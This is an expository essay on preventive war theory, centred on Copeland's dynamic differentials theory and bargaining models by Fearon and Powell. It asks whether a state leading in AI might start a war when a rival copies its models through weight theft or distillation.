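# Preventive War by Declining Leaders: Dynamic Differentials Theory and the Erosion of AI Leads

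## Preventive war, national decline and stolen AI models: the basic terms

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. Political scientists have studied such wars mainly by looking at armies, industry and population, which made some great powers stronger than others in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Artificial intelligence raises the question of whether a state that leads in a technology it believes decisive becomes more likely to attack when it sees a rival copying that technology. The United States is currently the leader in AI, and China, its nearest rival, is the follower. No state has gone to war over a lead in AI, so any answer has to come from theory, older wars and analogy.

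### Major war, prevention and preemption

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland defines a major war as an all-out war that involves all the great powers in a system and could end one of them as a sovereign state. The Second World War meets this definition because every great power of the day fought in it, and Germany for a time ceased to exist as a state. The Vietnam War killed many people but was not a major war in this sense, because no great power risked its existence there.

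A preventive war is defined by its motive and can be any size. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a familiar example. The Bush administration argued that Saddam Hussein would in time acquire weapons that made Iraq far more dangerous to confront, and that it was better to fight before then. The fear was that Iraq would narrow the gap in power with the United States, though nobody expected it to overtake the United States.

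A preventive attack has the same motive but is a limited use of force, open or covert, that may or may not lead to war. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, and no war followed.

A preemptive attack, by contrast, is a strike on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. A government that preempts believes war will come within days whatever it does, so its only choice is whether to strike first, whereas a government considering preventive war is still at peace and might remain so for decades. Preemption also doesn't require decline, since even a state that grows stronger every year would want to strike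 first if it were sure the enemy was coming.

Some analysts doubt that preemption and prevention can be distinguished so clearly. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argues that academics who fault the Bush administration for blurring the two words also have trouble separating them, and attributes much of the distinction to "a strong moral preference". This is a fair comment on how governments talk. Leaders use the word "preemption" because it sounds like self-defence, and outsiders can rarely check what a leader believed about an enemy's plans. But the two motives are still different, and only prevention has to do with losing a lead.

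In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Jack Levy traces the preventive motive to political leaders who perceive that their state's military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary's, and who fear the consequences. Because the motive depends on perception, leaders can act on a decline that is not happening or miss a real one. In Levy's account, a shift in power can lead to war by giving leaders this motive, but other considerations may outweigh it.

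### Who starts great wars

Theorists disagree about whether the rising or the declining state is more likely to attack. A. F. K. Organski gave the older view in the textbook *World Politics* (1958), arguing that peace is safest when a satisfied state is far ahead and that the danger grows as a dissatisfied challenger draws level. The likely aggressor is the challenger, while it is still the weaker of the two. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) offers a related account, in which a rising state tries to rewrite the rules of the international order as its power grows. In Copeland's dynamic differentials theory, by contrast, the state that starts a major war is the strongest military power of its day, and it attacks because it expects a deep and unavoidable decline. If China were closing on the United States in AI, and AI were the key to military power, Organski's theory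 would point to China as the likely aggressor and Copeland's to the United States.

### What there is to copy

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules a programmer wrote. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier without changing, because newer models have passed it.

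A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that hold what it has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, explains that the weights govern how a model prioritises the different parts of its input. To set the weights, the developer trains the model, running enormous numbers of examples through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs.

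Training a model takes computing power, or "compute", the processing capacity of specialised chips. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first and most expensive stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes compute, though far less per answer. A state with more chips can run more copies at once and so get more work out of the same model.

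This expensive training produces a file of numbers, called weights. RAND's researchers estimated in 2024 that the weights of a frontier model took up terabytes, which would fit on a handful of ordinary hard drives. They list only two other things a thief needs: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. A thief with all three has a complete copy at once and doesn't have to repeat the training, but would have to rebuild some of the software that companies wrap around a model, such as search tools and filters.

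Copying an AI model's weights differs from most military thefts because the thief gets a working model while the owner keeps its own and may not even know of the theft. By contrast, a spy who steals the drawings of a jet engine still needs years of metallurgy and tooling to build one that runs, and a navy that captures a ship deprives its owner of it. A leader whose weights are copied loses nothing in absolute terms and is worse off only relative to its rival.

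### Stealing, distilling, smuggling and lawful imitation

Weight theft means copying the file containing a model's weights without permission, either by breaking into a network or with an insider's help. If the owner trains a better model six months later, the thief still has only the old one and must steal again or learn to build models.

A rival can also steal the know-how needed to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, divides AI's ingredients into computing power, data and algorithms, as is usual, and examines what it would take to protect the algorithms. According to the report, a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", while stolen techniques give the means to build one generation of models after another. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method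 that rewards a model for answers that people prefer. A rival who had obtained the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few closely watched machines, but its techniques are spread across code, documents and what its staff remember. Experts at a 2025 RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the one behind today's language models could leak in a chat at a party. Stolen know-how is also harder to use than stolen weights. A training recipe does little for a state that lacks the chips, data and engineers to follow it, and it loses its value as a secret once somebody else discovers it independently, which for some techniques takes only weeks. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, since weights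 can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", which can be done without a break-in. The student's developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The most useful material is the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which companies usually hide from users and distillers try to extract. Even a small amount of material can be effective. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. The student gains part of the teacher's ability without getting its weights. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, how much ability the student gains depends on how many outputs the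 distiller can obtain and how much computing power it has for training.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a complaint by one of the leading American AI companies about Chinese competitors. The dispute is over distillation without permission, which often breaches the terms on which a company sells access to its model. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, also accepts distillation as a legitimate research technique, but describes its large-scale use by Chinese companies as a threat to American technological leadership. Anthropic and the agencies are parties to the dispute, but whether or not their charges are true, the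 agencies' language shows that officials of a leading state treat copying as a threat to the state's position.

Distillation requires an existing teacher model, so, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot by itself advance the state of the art. A follower that relied on distillation alone would gain on the leader but never pass it. It might pass the leader if it used distillation to catch up cheaply and spent the savings on its own research.

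Chip smuggling evades US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. It supplies computing power, but no model or know-how. Chips are also physical goods, so a buyer who wants ten thousand of them has to move ten thousand across a border. A shortage of chips can make copying models more attractive. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents. The review describes Chinese organisations using the output of American models partly to offset the tightening limits on chips. Copying can only partly replace chips, because training the student model still requires them.

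Much of the catching up in AI breaks no law or contract. Researchers publish their methods, engineers change jobs, and several groups often arrive at the same idea. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, reuse and modify. AI also gets cheaper to develop as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A follower can thus reach the leader's old level for a fraction of what the leader spent, without stealing anything. Lawful imitation narrows the gap just as theft does, but it gives a government worried about its position far less of a grievance.

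### How a leader can decline while it improves

A state is in relative decline when it loses power compared with a rival, even if its own power is growing. An AI lead is also relative. It is the gap between the leader's best systems and the follower's, and analysts usually measure it in months. If the follower's best system today matches the leader's best system from a year ago, the lead is twelve months.

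Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is twelve months ahead and keeps improving at a steady pace. Over the next year the follower, helped by copying, makes the progress that took the leader eighteen months. By then the leader's systems are better than ever, but its lead has fallen to six months, a decline that an official could not see by looking only at the leader's own laboratories.

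Months are a crude measure of a lead, however, because each month represents more progress when development speeds up. If a lead shrank from twelve months to eight while the pace of improvement doubled, the gap in ability would still grow, since eight months at the new pace bring as much improvement as sixteen at the old. Two officials with the same data could then disagree about whether their country was declining.

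Copeland's theory concerns military power, so a shrinking AI lead counts as decline only to the extent that leaders expect AI to decide wars or to drive the economic growth that pays for armies. A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power might be alarmed at losing a few months of its lead, while one that regarded AI as one industry among many could lose the whole lead without feeling weaker.

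## The claim that dominant states in decline start major wars

Suppose a state has twice the military power of its nearest rival. Its leaders have little reason to think about war if they expect to keep that margin for fifty years, but if they expect the rival to draw level in ten years and then pull ahead, they may consider going to war while they are still stronger. Copeland uses the term "dynamic differential" for the gap in military power together with its expected trend. It is the independent variable of his theory, the factor he expects to explain the timing of major wars.

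Copeland developed the idea in an argument with other realists, scholars who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power. Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau expect war when one state is far stronger than the rest, and they attribute the attack to greed, glory or a "lust for power". Kenneth Waltz and other neorealists focus mainly on the number of great powers. Copeland objects that both approaches are too static. Europe had several great powers for generations before 1914, so their number cannot explain why war came then and not ten years earlier. Organski and Gilpin do study change over time, but Copeland thinks they identify the wrong state as the attacker.

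Dynamic differentials theory consists of three claims. First, the state most likely to start a major war is the dominant military power once it has begun to decline. Second, how strong that state must be depends on polarity, the number of great powers in the system. It needs marked military superiority when there are several great powers, but against a single rival it may attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes when it is the weaker. Third, war becomes more likely when the state's leaders see its decline as both deep and inevitable.

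### Military rank and the power behind it

"Dominant" here refers to military power alone, so a state can be dominant without leading the international order. Germany was in this position in 1914. Britain had the largest empire and navy and was the centre of world finance, but Germany was the strongest military power on the continent. Organski therefore treats Germany as the challenger, while Copeland treats it as the dominant state, and much of their disagreement comes from this difference in labels.

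Copeland distinguishes military power from economic power and potential power. *Another Realist Reading of the Origins of Major War* (Wei Zongyou, 2002), a Chinese review of Copeland's book, defines economic power as a state's total economic activity, measured by gross national product. It defines potential power as everything the state could eventually turn into economic output, including population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land.

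These distinctions explain how the strongest state can expect to decline. A country may have the best army in its region but a smaller population and economy than its neighbour. Its lead lasts only until the neighbour uses its people and resources to build up industry, and then a stronger army. According to Wei, Copeland argues that German leaders thought themselves militarily superior after 1904 but still feared Russia, which was industrialising fast and had far more potential power. Technology is part of potential power on this list, so a lead in AI would count as potential power first, and as military power only once armed forces had put it to use.

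Even three kinds of power may be too few. In a later article, *Preventive War*, Levy observes that governments worry about specific things. In the mid-1930s, France feared the growth of the German army, while Britain was preoccupied with the German air force. Japan in 1941 worried most about its shortage of resources and about American economic power. Two states watching the same rival can disagree about how fast it is rising, and a single ranking of military strength doesn't show that disagreement.

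### From fear of decline to an attack

The argument for the first claim has several premises. States want security above all, and their leaders pursue it rationally. No government can be sure what another will want in ten or twenty years. A state gaining relative power does better to postpone any fight, while one losing it risks facing an attack, or demands backed by the threat of one, when it can no longer resist. Only a state that is strong now can hope to win a war against other great powers. If these premises hold, rising states will wait and weak states will not start a major war, so only a strong state in decline has both a motive to start one and a chance of winning. Wei notes that the argument implies every major war must be preventive, as long as states are rational and seek security.

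A calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than anything in the book, shows how the premises work together. Suppose a dominant state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 30 per cent chance in fifteen years, and its leaders care only about survival. If they see a 25 per cent chance that the rival will attack once it is ahead, waiting gives them a 75 per cent chance of avoiding war and a 7.5 per cent chance of fighting and winning. Their total chance of survival is 82.5 per cent, so they should wait. If they put the chance of a later attack at 60 per cent, waiting gives them only a 58 per cent chance of survival, so they should fight now. Fighting now becomes the better choice when the chance of a later attack exceeds about 43 per cent. For a weaker state, with a 40 per cent chance of winning today and 10 per cent later, that threshold is about 67 per cent. Real leaders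 would also count the destruction that even a victorious war brings, which raises both thresholds.

**Rational leaders and long wars.** Some theorists doubt that a rational government would ever choose a major war. Woosang Kim and James Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their account, big wars begin as small ones and grow when other powers intervene, as the Thirty Years' War grew out of a Bohemian revolt and the First World War out of Austria's attack on Serbia. Shifts in power cause the small wars, which become big ones only in the right circumstances.

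Copeland can accept some of this. His attacker needs military superiority partly because only a superior state can expect to win with tolerable losses. He also allows for wars that nobody fully intended. A declining state usually has milder options than attacking, such as a harder diplomatic line or a deliberate crisis, and a rational leader prefers them if they can stop the decline. But these measures can set off a spiral of hostility that ends in war anyway, so the leader must weigh the danger of escalation against the danger of continued decline. The same dilemma is central to what Copeland now calls "dynamic realism". The foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft describes it as a tension between the risk of spirals of misunderstanding and the risk of doing too little to build the nation's power. Including this trade-off extends the theory to crises as well as wars, but also makes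 it harder to test, because a declining state that provokes a crisis and then backs down fits the theory about as well as one that attacks.

In the calculation above, the decision depended on how likely the rival was to attack once it was stronger. Copeland assumes only that leaders are uncertain about this, and uncertainty alone doesn't make an attack likely. A government that put the risk at one in ten would do better to stay at peace.

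According to Levy, a declining state has to fear losing bargaining leverage and facing growing demands as its rival gets stronger, as well as outright attack. The rising state might promise restraint, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is the stronger, which theorists call the commitment problem. How much this worries a declining state must depend on who is making the promise, so Levy expects the preventive motive to be stronger between states with an old rivalry or an unsettled territorial dispute.

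The form of government may matter too. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) examined the historical record of declining powers and found that authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one against a rising challenger. Declining democracies accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on how the challenger was governed. Schweller's argument concerns strong opponents, so the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 does not refute it. Levy still thinks the absolute claim is too strong, but he finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who believed that the American public would back really bold action only out of "great anger or great fright", and that a sudden rise in an adversary's capability would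 not frighten it enough.

Copeland has two replies. The first is that the premise concerns future intentions, and a friendly government can fall or change its mind after its country has grown strong. The second is that he deliberately treats domestic politics as a constant to isolate how shifts in power affect a state's behaviour, much as an economist might assume that all firms maximise profit. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it gives no grounds for expecting a democracy and a dictatorship in the same position to act alike. Schweller's evidence suggests that they have acted differently, although democratic great powers are fairly recent and there are few cases of one in deep decline.

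Copeland sees no logical reason for a state to attack while it is still rising, because by waiting it could reach the same goals more easily and with fewer losses. He argues that this holds even for a state that wants prestige more than safety, since a quick victory with few losses brings more prestige than a hard one.

In his 1987 article, Levy found some support for this in experimental psychology. People tend to take a sure gain even when a gamble would pay 20 or 30 per cent more on average, but they will gamble to avoid a sure loss even when the gamble would lose more on average. A rising state with its gains nearly assured should therefore be cautious, and a declining one should be reckless. The experiments tested individuals choosing between lotteries, which is very different from a cabinet deciding on war. The findings are also hard to reconcile with Copeland's reasoning, because a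 leader who gambles in this way is not the rational calculator his theory assumes.

But a rising state that dislikes the present order has to live under it while it waits. In Kim and Morrow's mathematical model, a rising state is more willing to fight when it tolerates risk well, is dissatisfied with the existing settlement and expects war to do it little harm. So a dissatisfied rising state can have a rational motive to attack early, which Copeland's argument leaves out. It may also doubt that other states will let it finish its rise. Before 1914, German leaders feared that Britain would attack their growing fleet as it had attacked Denmark's in 1807, when it bombarded Copenhagen and captured the ships. Rising states also do not always avoid confrontation. Levy asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 when it could have delayed until its own army was ready.

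Richard Jordan (2022) goes further and disagrees with Copeland on the facts. In *International Studies Review*, Jordan separates preventive wars from accidental ones and from revisionist ones, which a state fights to change the existing order, and argues that rising states have usually started the major wars that accompany great-power transitions. Part of this dispute may again be about labels. The war of 1914 counts against Copeland if one sees Germany as overtaking Britain, but in his favour if one sees it as about to fall behind Russia.

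Levy and Copeland largely agree that the states that start preventive wars are usually strong. In Levy's view, weaker states rarely fight such wars because they are unlikely to win them. He treats Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. Japan expected a future so bleak that it accepted poor odds. Levy's 1987 article adds that a state with an enormous advantage over a small but growing opponent also has less reason to act, because it faces no immediate threat to its position. The motive should therefore be strongest in states whose lead is large enough to win a war but too small to make them feel safe.

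### Two great powers or several

Suppose there are five great powers, and the strongest fears the growth of the second. If the strongest attacks, the others may join the victim, so it must be strong enough to fight a coalition. Even if it wins, it may be exhausted and face neighbours who stayed out of the war. It also has a better alternative to war than a state with only one serious rival, because it may be able to find allies to help deter the rising state later.

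These restraints weaken when there are only two great powers. No third state is strong enough to tip the balance against a declining state that attacks, to profit from its exhaustion, or to do much to protect it once it has fallen behind. Copeland therefore expects a declining state in a two-power system to consider war even without superiority. He cites Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs, pairs that went to war when they were essentially equal. Classical realists expect a balance of power to keep the peace, so they have difficulty explaining these wars.

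The neorealists had drawn the opposite conclusion about two-power systems. They argued that two great powers are less likely to be dragged into war by small allies, more likely to stand firm in distant disputes and less likely to neglect their own armaments. Copeland can accept all of this, because the neorealist argument is mostly about how states blunder into war or fail to deter it, while his is about a state that decides its position will only get worse.

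The allowance for two-power systems strains the theory's central claim, however, because a state that is merely equal, or even second, can attack. The attacker is therefore not always the strongest military power, but in every case it is declining and still strong enough to have a real chance of winning. If the United States and China are the only great powers that count today, then under Copeland's theory a declining state would need less relative military strength to start a preventive war than Germany did in 1914.

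### Whether anything could refute it

Almost every state is losing ground to some other state by some measure, and leaders who want a war for other reasons have a strong incentive to say that time is against them. Levy pointed out in 1987 that a government may launch a purely aggressive war and justify it as a necessary response to a fast-rising adversary. From the outside, such a war looks the same as a preventive one, so historians have to find out what the decision-makers believed and wanted, preferably from papers they did not write for the public.

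Copeland draws on British, French, German, Austrian and American archives to examine what Wei counts as thirteen cases from ten historical periods. If leaders wrote in private, before deciding on war, that their country would soon be weaker and must fight first, that is evidence for the theory. Evidence that the attackers expected to grow stronger would count heavily against it. So would a major war begun by a second-rank power in a system of several great powers, since scholars can estimate military rank without knowing what leaders thought.

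The claim is still somewhat loose, because an analyst with three kinds of power to choose from can usually find one in which the attacker was slipping. Germany before 1914, for example, was growing quickly by most measures other than the comparison with Russia. Two enemies may also each believe that time favours the other, in which case whichever side attacks will have feared decline. Levy suggests France and Prussia in 1870 as an example, when the French feared a rising Prussia and the Prussians worried about French army reforms.

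The assumptions can also make the theory too hard to disprove. If rational, security-seeking states fight major wars only for preventive reasons, a defender can dismiss any other major war by saying that the state that started it was irrational or wanted something besides security. Copeland mostly avoids this defense. He argues that even Hitler's war arose mainly from fear of Soviet growth. This claim makes the theory testable, though Wei, an admiring reviewer, expects some readers to reject it.

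### Where Organski, Gilpin and Levy part from Copeland

Organski and Copeland agree that static comparisons of strength are not enough to explain major wars. In Organski's power transition theory, the challenger attacks as it catches up with the dominant state, because the existing order denies it status and rewards. In Copeland's theory, by contrast, the dominant state attacks while it is still ahead, because it fears decline.

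The evidence on relative strength in the two world wars favours Copeland, and much of it comes from his opponents. Organski and his co-author Jacek Kugler concluded that Germany had clearly surpassed Britain by 1913. Kugler and William Domke later estimated that Germany in 1914 was almost as powerful as Britain, Russia and France combined, and that in 1939–40 it was nearly twice as strong as Britain and France together. Neither war began when the two leading states were equal. Organski and Kugler responded by comparing alliances, and Kim found in a statistical study that major wars do occur near equality once the strength of allies is included. Copeland replies that his opponents have conceded the main point, since both sides now accept that one state was well ahead of every other. This does not establish that state's motive, because a state that has recently overtaken the old leader and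 still resents its place in the order could be just as far ahead as one that fears decline.

Kim and Morrow raise a different objection to power transition theory. If states bargain rationally, a rising power should win concessions step by step as it grows, so its grievances should never accumulate enough to cause a major war. The point at which it equals its rival also has no special significance, because a foreseeable shift in power should affect its demands in the same way whether it reaches 70, 100 or 130 per cent of the rival's strength.

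Gilpin is harder to place. Copeland groups him with Organski as a theorist of hegemonic stability, who believes that one powerful state keeps order until a challenger approaches it in power, but Levy counts Gilpin's theory among those centered on the logic of preventive war. The two readings are compatible if a transition frightens the leader as well as tempting the challenger, but then the theory no longer firmly predicts who strikes first.

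Levy disagrees with Copeland about how much decline can explain. He thinks any state losing ground to a particular adversary may act on the preventive motive, though the motive may be more common in leading states. He expects its strength to vary with leaders' appetite for risk, the military's influence and domestic politics, all of which Copeland leaves out. Levy also knows of no historical case in which the preventive motive was enough on its own to produce a war, so he prefers to speak of a preventive strategy rather than of preventive wars as a type. He credits Copeland with a more integrated theory than the rest of the field, which has mostly offered separate hypotheses.

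Copeland applied the theory to China in the book's last chapter. As Wei summarises it, a rising China had every reason to keep the peace, and the United States in 2000 was so far ahead in military, economic and potential power that engagement was the sensible policy. The choice would be harder in ten or twenty years if Chinese growth continued. American leaders would then decide whether to turn to containment based less on China's goodwill than on how deep and inevitable they thought their country's decline was.

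## How deep, certain and lasting decline must be before war pays

Copeland sorts declines by depth and inevitability. Depth is how far a state expects to fall before its position stops worsening, and inevitability is how certain it is that it will fall if it keeps its present policies. If a state expects to slip from twice its rival's strength to one and a half times, its decline is shallow, however sure its leaders are that it is coming. A fall to half its rival's strength would be deep, but leaders who put the chance of that at one in ten have little reason to fight over it.

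Leaders have to guess how deep and lasting their decline will be. Levy suggests that when they cannot tell how far a rival will rise, they judge by how fast it is rising. Speed also matters because a rapid shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or come to terms. Scholars face a similar difficulty, since *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a statistical test of the argument needs a measure of what leaders expected, not just of the power their states had.

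### Three forms of decline

As Wei sets out in the review, Copeland distinguishes three ways a great power can lose ground. The first is entrenched relative stagnation, in which a state's economy, technology and society keep deteriorating compared with those of other states. In the second, a state is militarily strong but has less economic and potential power than its rival. The third is a power oscillation, a loss of military or geopolitical position caused by a rival's short-term success in an arms race or in winning allies.

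Copeland regards stagnation and a weak economic base as deep, irreversible problems. He expects that a great power with either problem will generally start a preventive war, whether it has one serious rival or several. A power oscillation is shallower and less certain to continue, but it will leave the state at a disadvantage if its leaders do nothing. He expects them to respond with a hard-line policy or a deliberate crisis, and hardly ever with war.

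The difference arises because governments can counter an oscillation. If a rival builds more tanks or signs up an ally, a state can build more tanks too or try to break up the alliance. But it cannot double its population in ten years, and if its economy is already the smaller one, extra spending on arms takes money from the investment it would need to catch up. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 were closer to an oscillation. They threatened to improve the Soviet position quickly, but the United States could hope to have them removed, so it blockaded the island and accepted some risk of war without starting one.

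It is not always clear which form of decline a state faces. Before 1914, German leaders watched Russia reform its army and modernise its railways, a programme due for completion by 1917. This could have been a temporary Russian success in an arms race, which Germany might have matched, or the first military result of Russia's larger population and growing industry, which Germany could not match. An analyst who knows that Germany went to war will be inclined to choose the second description, so the classification should rest on how German leaders understood the programme before they decided.

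### Patience, crisis or war

In Copeland's account, leaders choosing between patience, a hard-line policy and war compare three risks: losing a major war, continued decline, and a hard-line policy escalating into a war they did not choose. They treat deliberately starting a war as a last resort because every other policy only risks one. Bismarck, whom Levy quotes, said that preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death".

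Suppose, using invented numbers, that a declining state has a 70 per cent chance of surviving a war now and a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it carries on as it is. Taking a hard line has a 20 per cent chance of leading to war, which the state would survive at the same 70 per cent odds. If there is no war, the hard line has a 60 per cent chance of halting the decline, which would raise the chance of survival to 95 per cent. If the decline continues, the chance stays at 50 per cent. The hard line therefore gives a 75.6 per cent chance of survival overall, so the leaders should provoke a crisis rather than start a war.

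Now suppose that the decline comes from a weak economic base and that a hard line has only a 20 per cent chance of halting it, with everything else unchanged. The chance of survival under a hard line drops to about 61 per cent, and war becomes the best of three bad choices. This is why Copeland can expect an oscillation to cause crises and stagnation to cause wars, even when the two look equally alarming at first.

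The risk of sliding into war mainly deters states that are not in serious trouble from taking a hard line. In the first case, raising that risk from 20 to 60 per cent reduces the chance of survival under a hard line only to about 73 per cent, which is still better than attacking. But if carrying on as before offered an 80 per cent chance of survival, the same rise in risk would reduce the chance under a hard line from about 85 per cent to about 78, and the leaders would do better to wait. The risk would push a state towards deliberate war only if an accidental war were likely to begin on worse terms, for instance because the rival had time to mobilise.

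A declining state can also seek allies or imported weapons before it fights, so the comparison should include these options. Levy gives the example of Israel after Czechoslovakia agreed to sell arms to Egypt in 1955. Israeli leaders already believed that a second round of war was coming, and their failure to get weapons from France or the United States made attacking first more attractive.

### Why the two states cannot strike a bargain

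The comparison so far leaves out negotiation. War destroys lives and property, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, criticizes arguments about preventive war for typically ignoring this. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it could offer enough concessions, now and later, that the declining state would no longer want to attack.

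Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. No court or police force can make great powers keep their agreements, so a declining state discounts any promise of later concessions and may fight while it is still ahead.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. In the model, two states share a benefit, such as territory or trade, that is worth 1 every year. Both value each year's benefit at a fixed fraction of the previous year's, called the discount factor. If the discount factor is 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Either state can go to war, which destroys part of the stream and gives the rest to the winner.

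Suppose that two states have 10 to share in peace but only 9 after a war, and that the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today. Its war value, what it can expect from fighting, is 0.7 × 9, or 6.3. The rising state's is 2.7. A bargain seems easy, because both would do better than by fighting if the declining state took 0.65 of the benefit every year and its rival took 0.35. Their shares would then be worth 6.5 and 3.5.

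But suppose that the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.5 next year. War will then be worth 4.5 to the rising state, so it will no longer settle for a share worth 3.5. The most it can credibly offer today is all of this year's benefit, worth 1, plus everything beyond its own 4.5 from next year on. That remainder is 5.5, which is worth 4.95 today. The declining state would get at most 5.95 from a deal and expects 6.3 from war, so it attacks.

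Powell's general condition is that peace breaks down when the declining state's war value now, plus the rising state's discounted war value in the next period, exceeds everything there is to divide:

W(decliner, now) + δ × W(riser, next period) > total

Here W is a war value and δ is the discount factor. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the left side is 6.3 + 4.05 = 10.35, which is more than 10, so the states fight. If the chance falls only to 0.6, the left side is 6.3 + 3.24 = 9.54, and they can make a deal. The dividing line in this example is a fall to about 0.54, a loss of about sixteen percentage points.

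The result depends heavily on how destructive the war would be. If it destroyed a fifth of the total, the declining state's chance of winning would have to fall below about 0.39 to bring war, and if it destroyed three-tenths, below about 0.19. If it destroyed half, no fall would be enough. The declining state's war value would be 3.5, and even a rival certain to win next year would have a discounted war value of only 4.5, for a sum of 8, which is less than the total of 10. On this reasoning, two states that expect a nuclear war to ruin most of what they are competing for should be able to accept almost any shift in power. They might still use limited force if they believed it would stay limited.

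### Fear of a worse peace

In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it expects to have to accept a worse peace later, not because it expects to be attacked. He gives the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great leverage over a country that depended on oil.

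The bargaining model differs here from Copeland, whose declining state worries that its rival's future intentions may turn out to be hostile. In the model, each state understands the other perfectly, and neither is bent on conquest. Even a friendly government in the rising state would ask for better terms once it could get them. But the declining state also has less to lose. It can survive worse terms on trade or influence, and leaders who would fight a major war to survive might not fight one over those terms. The commitment problem makes preventive war possible between reasonable governments, but how often it leads to a major war depends on how much the declining state would lose by accepting the worse peace.

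Fearon is cautious about applying the argument to 1914. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its growing strength to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made Berlin more willing to risk war, but that it is hard to argue this fear caused the war by itself.

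A rising state may avoid being attacked if it can limit its own strength by handing over or giving up some of what makes it powerful. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to allow its neighbours gains of their own. This solution works only for some kinds of power, because a state can hand over a province but not a growing population or a better school system.

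The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not worsen and it would not need to attack now. But its rival knows that next year, with a lower chance of winning, the declining state would rather concede than fight. Alliances and troops stationed on a disputed border may help a little, since they make it harder for a government to back down.

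Powell describes another route to war that involves no decline. Two states may be able to deter each other indefinitely, but only through heavy annual spending on arms. If this burden exceeds the expected cost of a war that would remove the threat, at least one of them will prefer to fight. Powell cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the cost, if it continued indefinitely, would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A historian who saw only part of this reasoning might easily mistake it for fear of decline. Copeland's claim that decline is what moves strong states to attack should therefore be distinguished from the wish to end an expensive rivalry.

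### Sudden shifts and slow ones

Powell's examples involve large, rapid changes in power, whereas Copeland's theory is mostly about industry and population, which change over decades. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, connects the two by modeling shifts that can continue over any number of periods. He finds that slow changes can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that a shift may cause war only after a delay.

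In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.6 and then stopped falling, and this did not cause a war. Suppose instead that it drops by ten points a year for three years, to 0.4. Even if the rival handed over the entire benefit in each of those years, peace would be worth at most about 6.06 to the declining state, because from the fourth year on the rival could insist on a share worth 5.4 for itself. War now is still worth 6.3, so the three losses together are enough to cause a war, though no single year's loss is.

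If the fall from 0.7 to 0.5 will come in one step ten years from now, the declining state has no reason to fight yet. It can collect concessions for most of the decade while its military position stays the same, and the loss is too distant to matter much. The danger of war comes just before the drop, so a long peace after a rival starts to grow is poor evidence that the growth is harmless.

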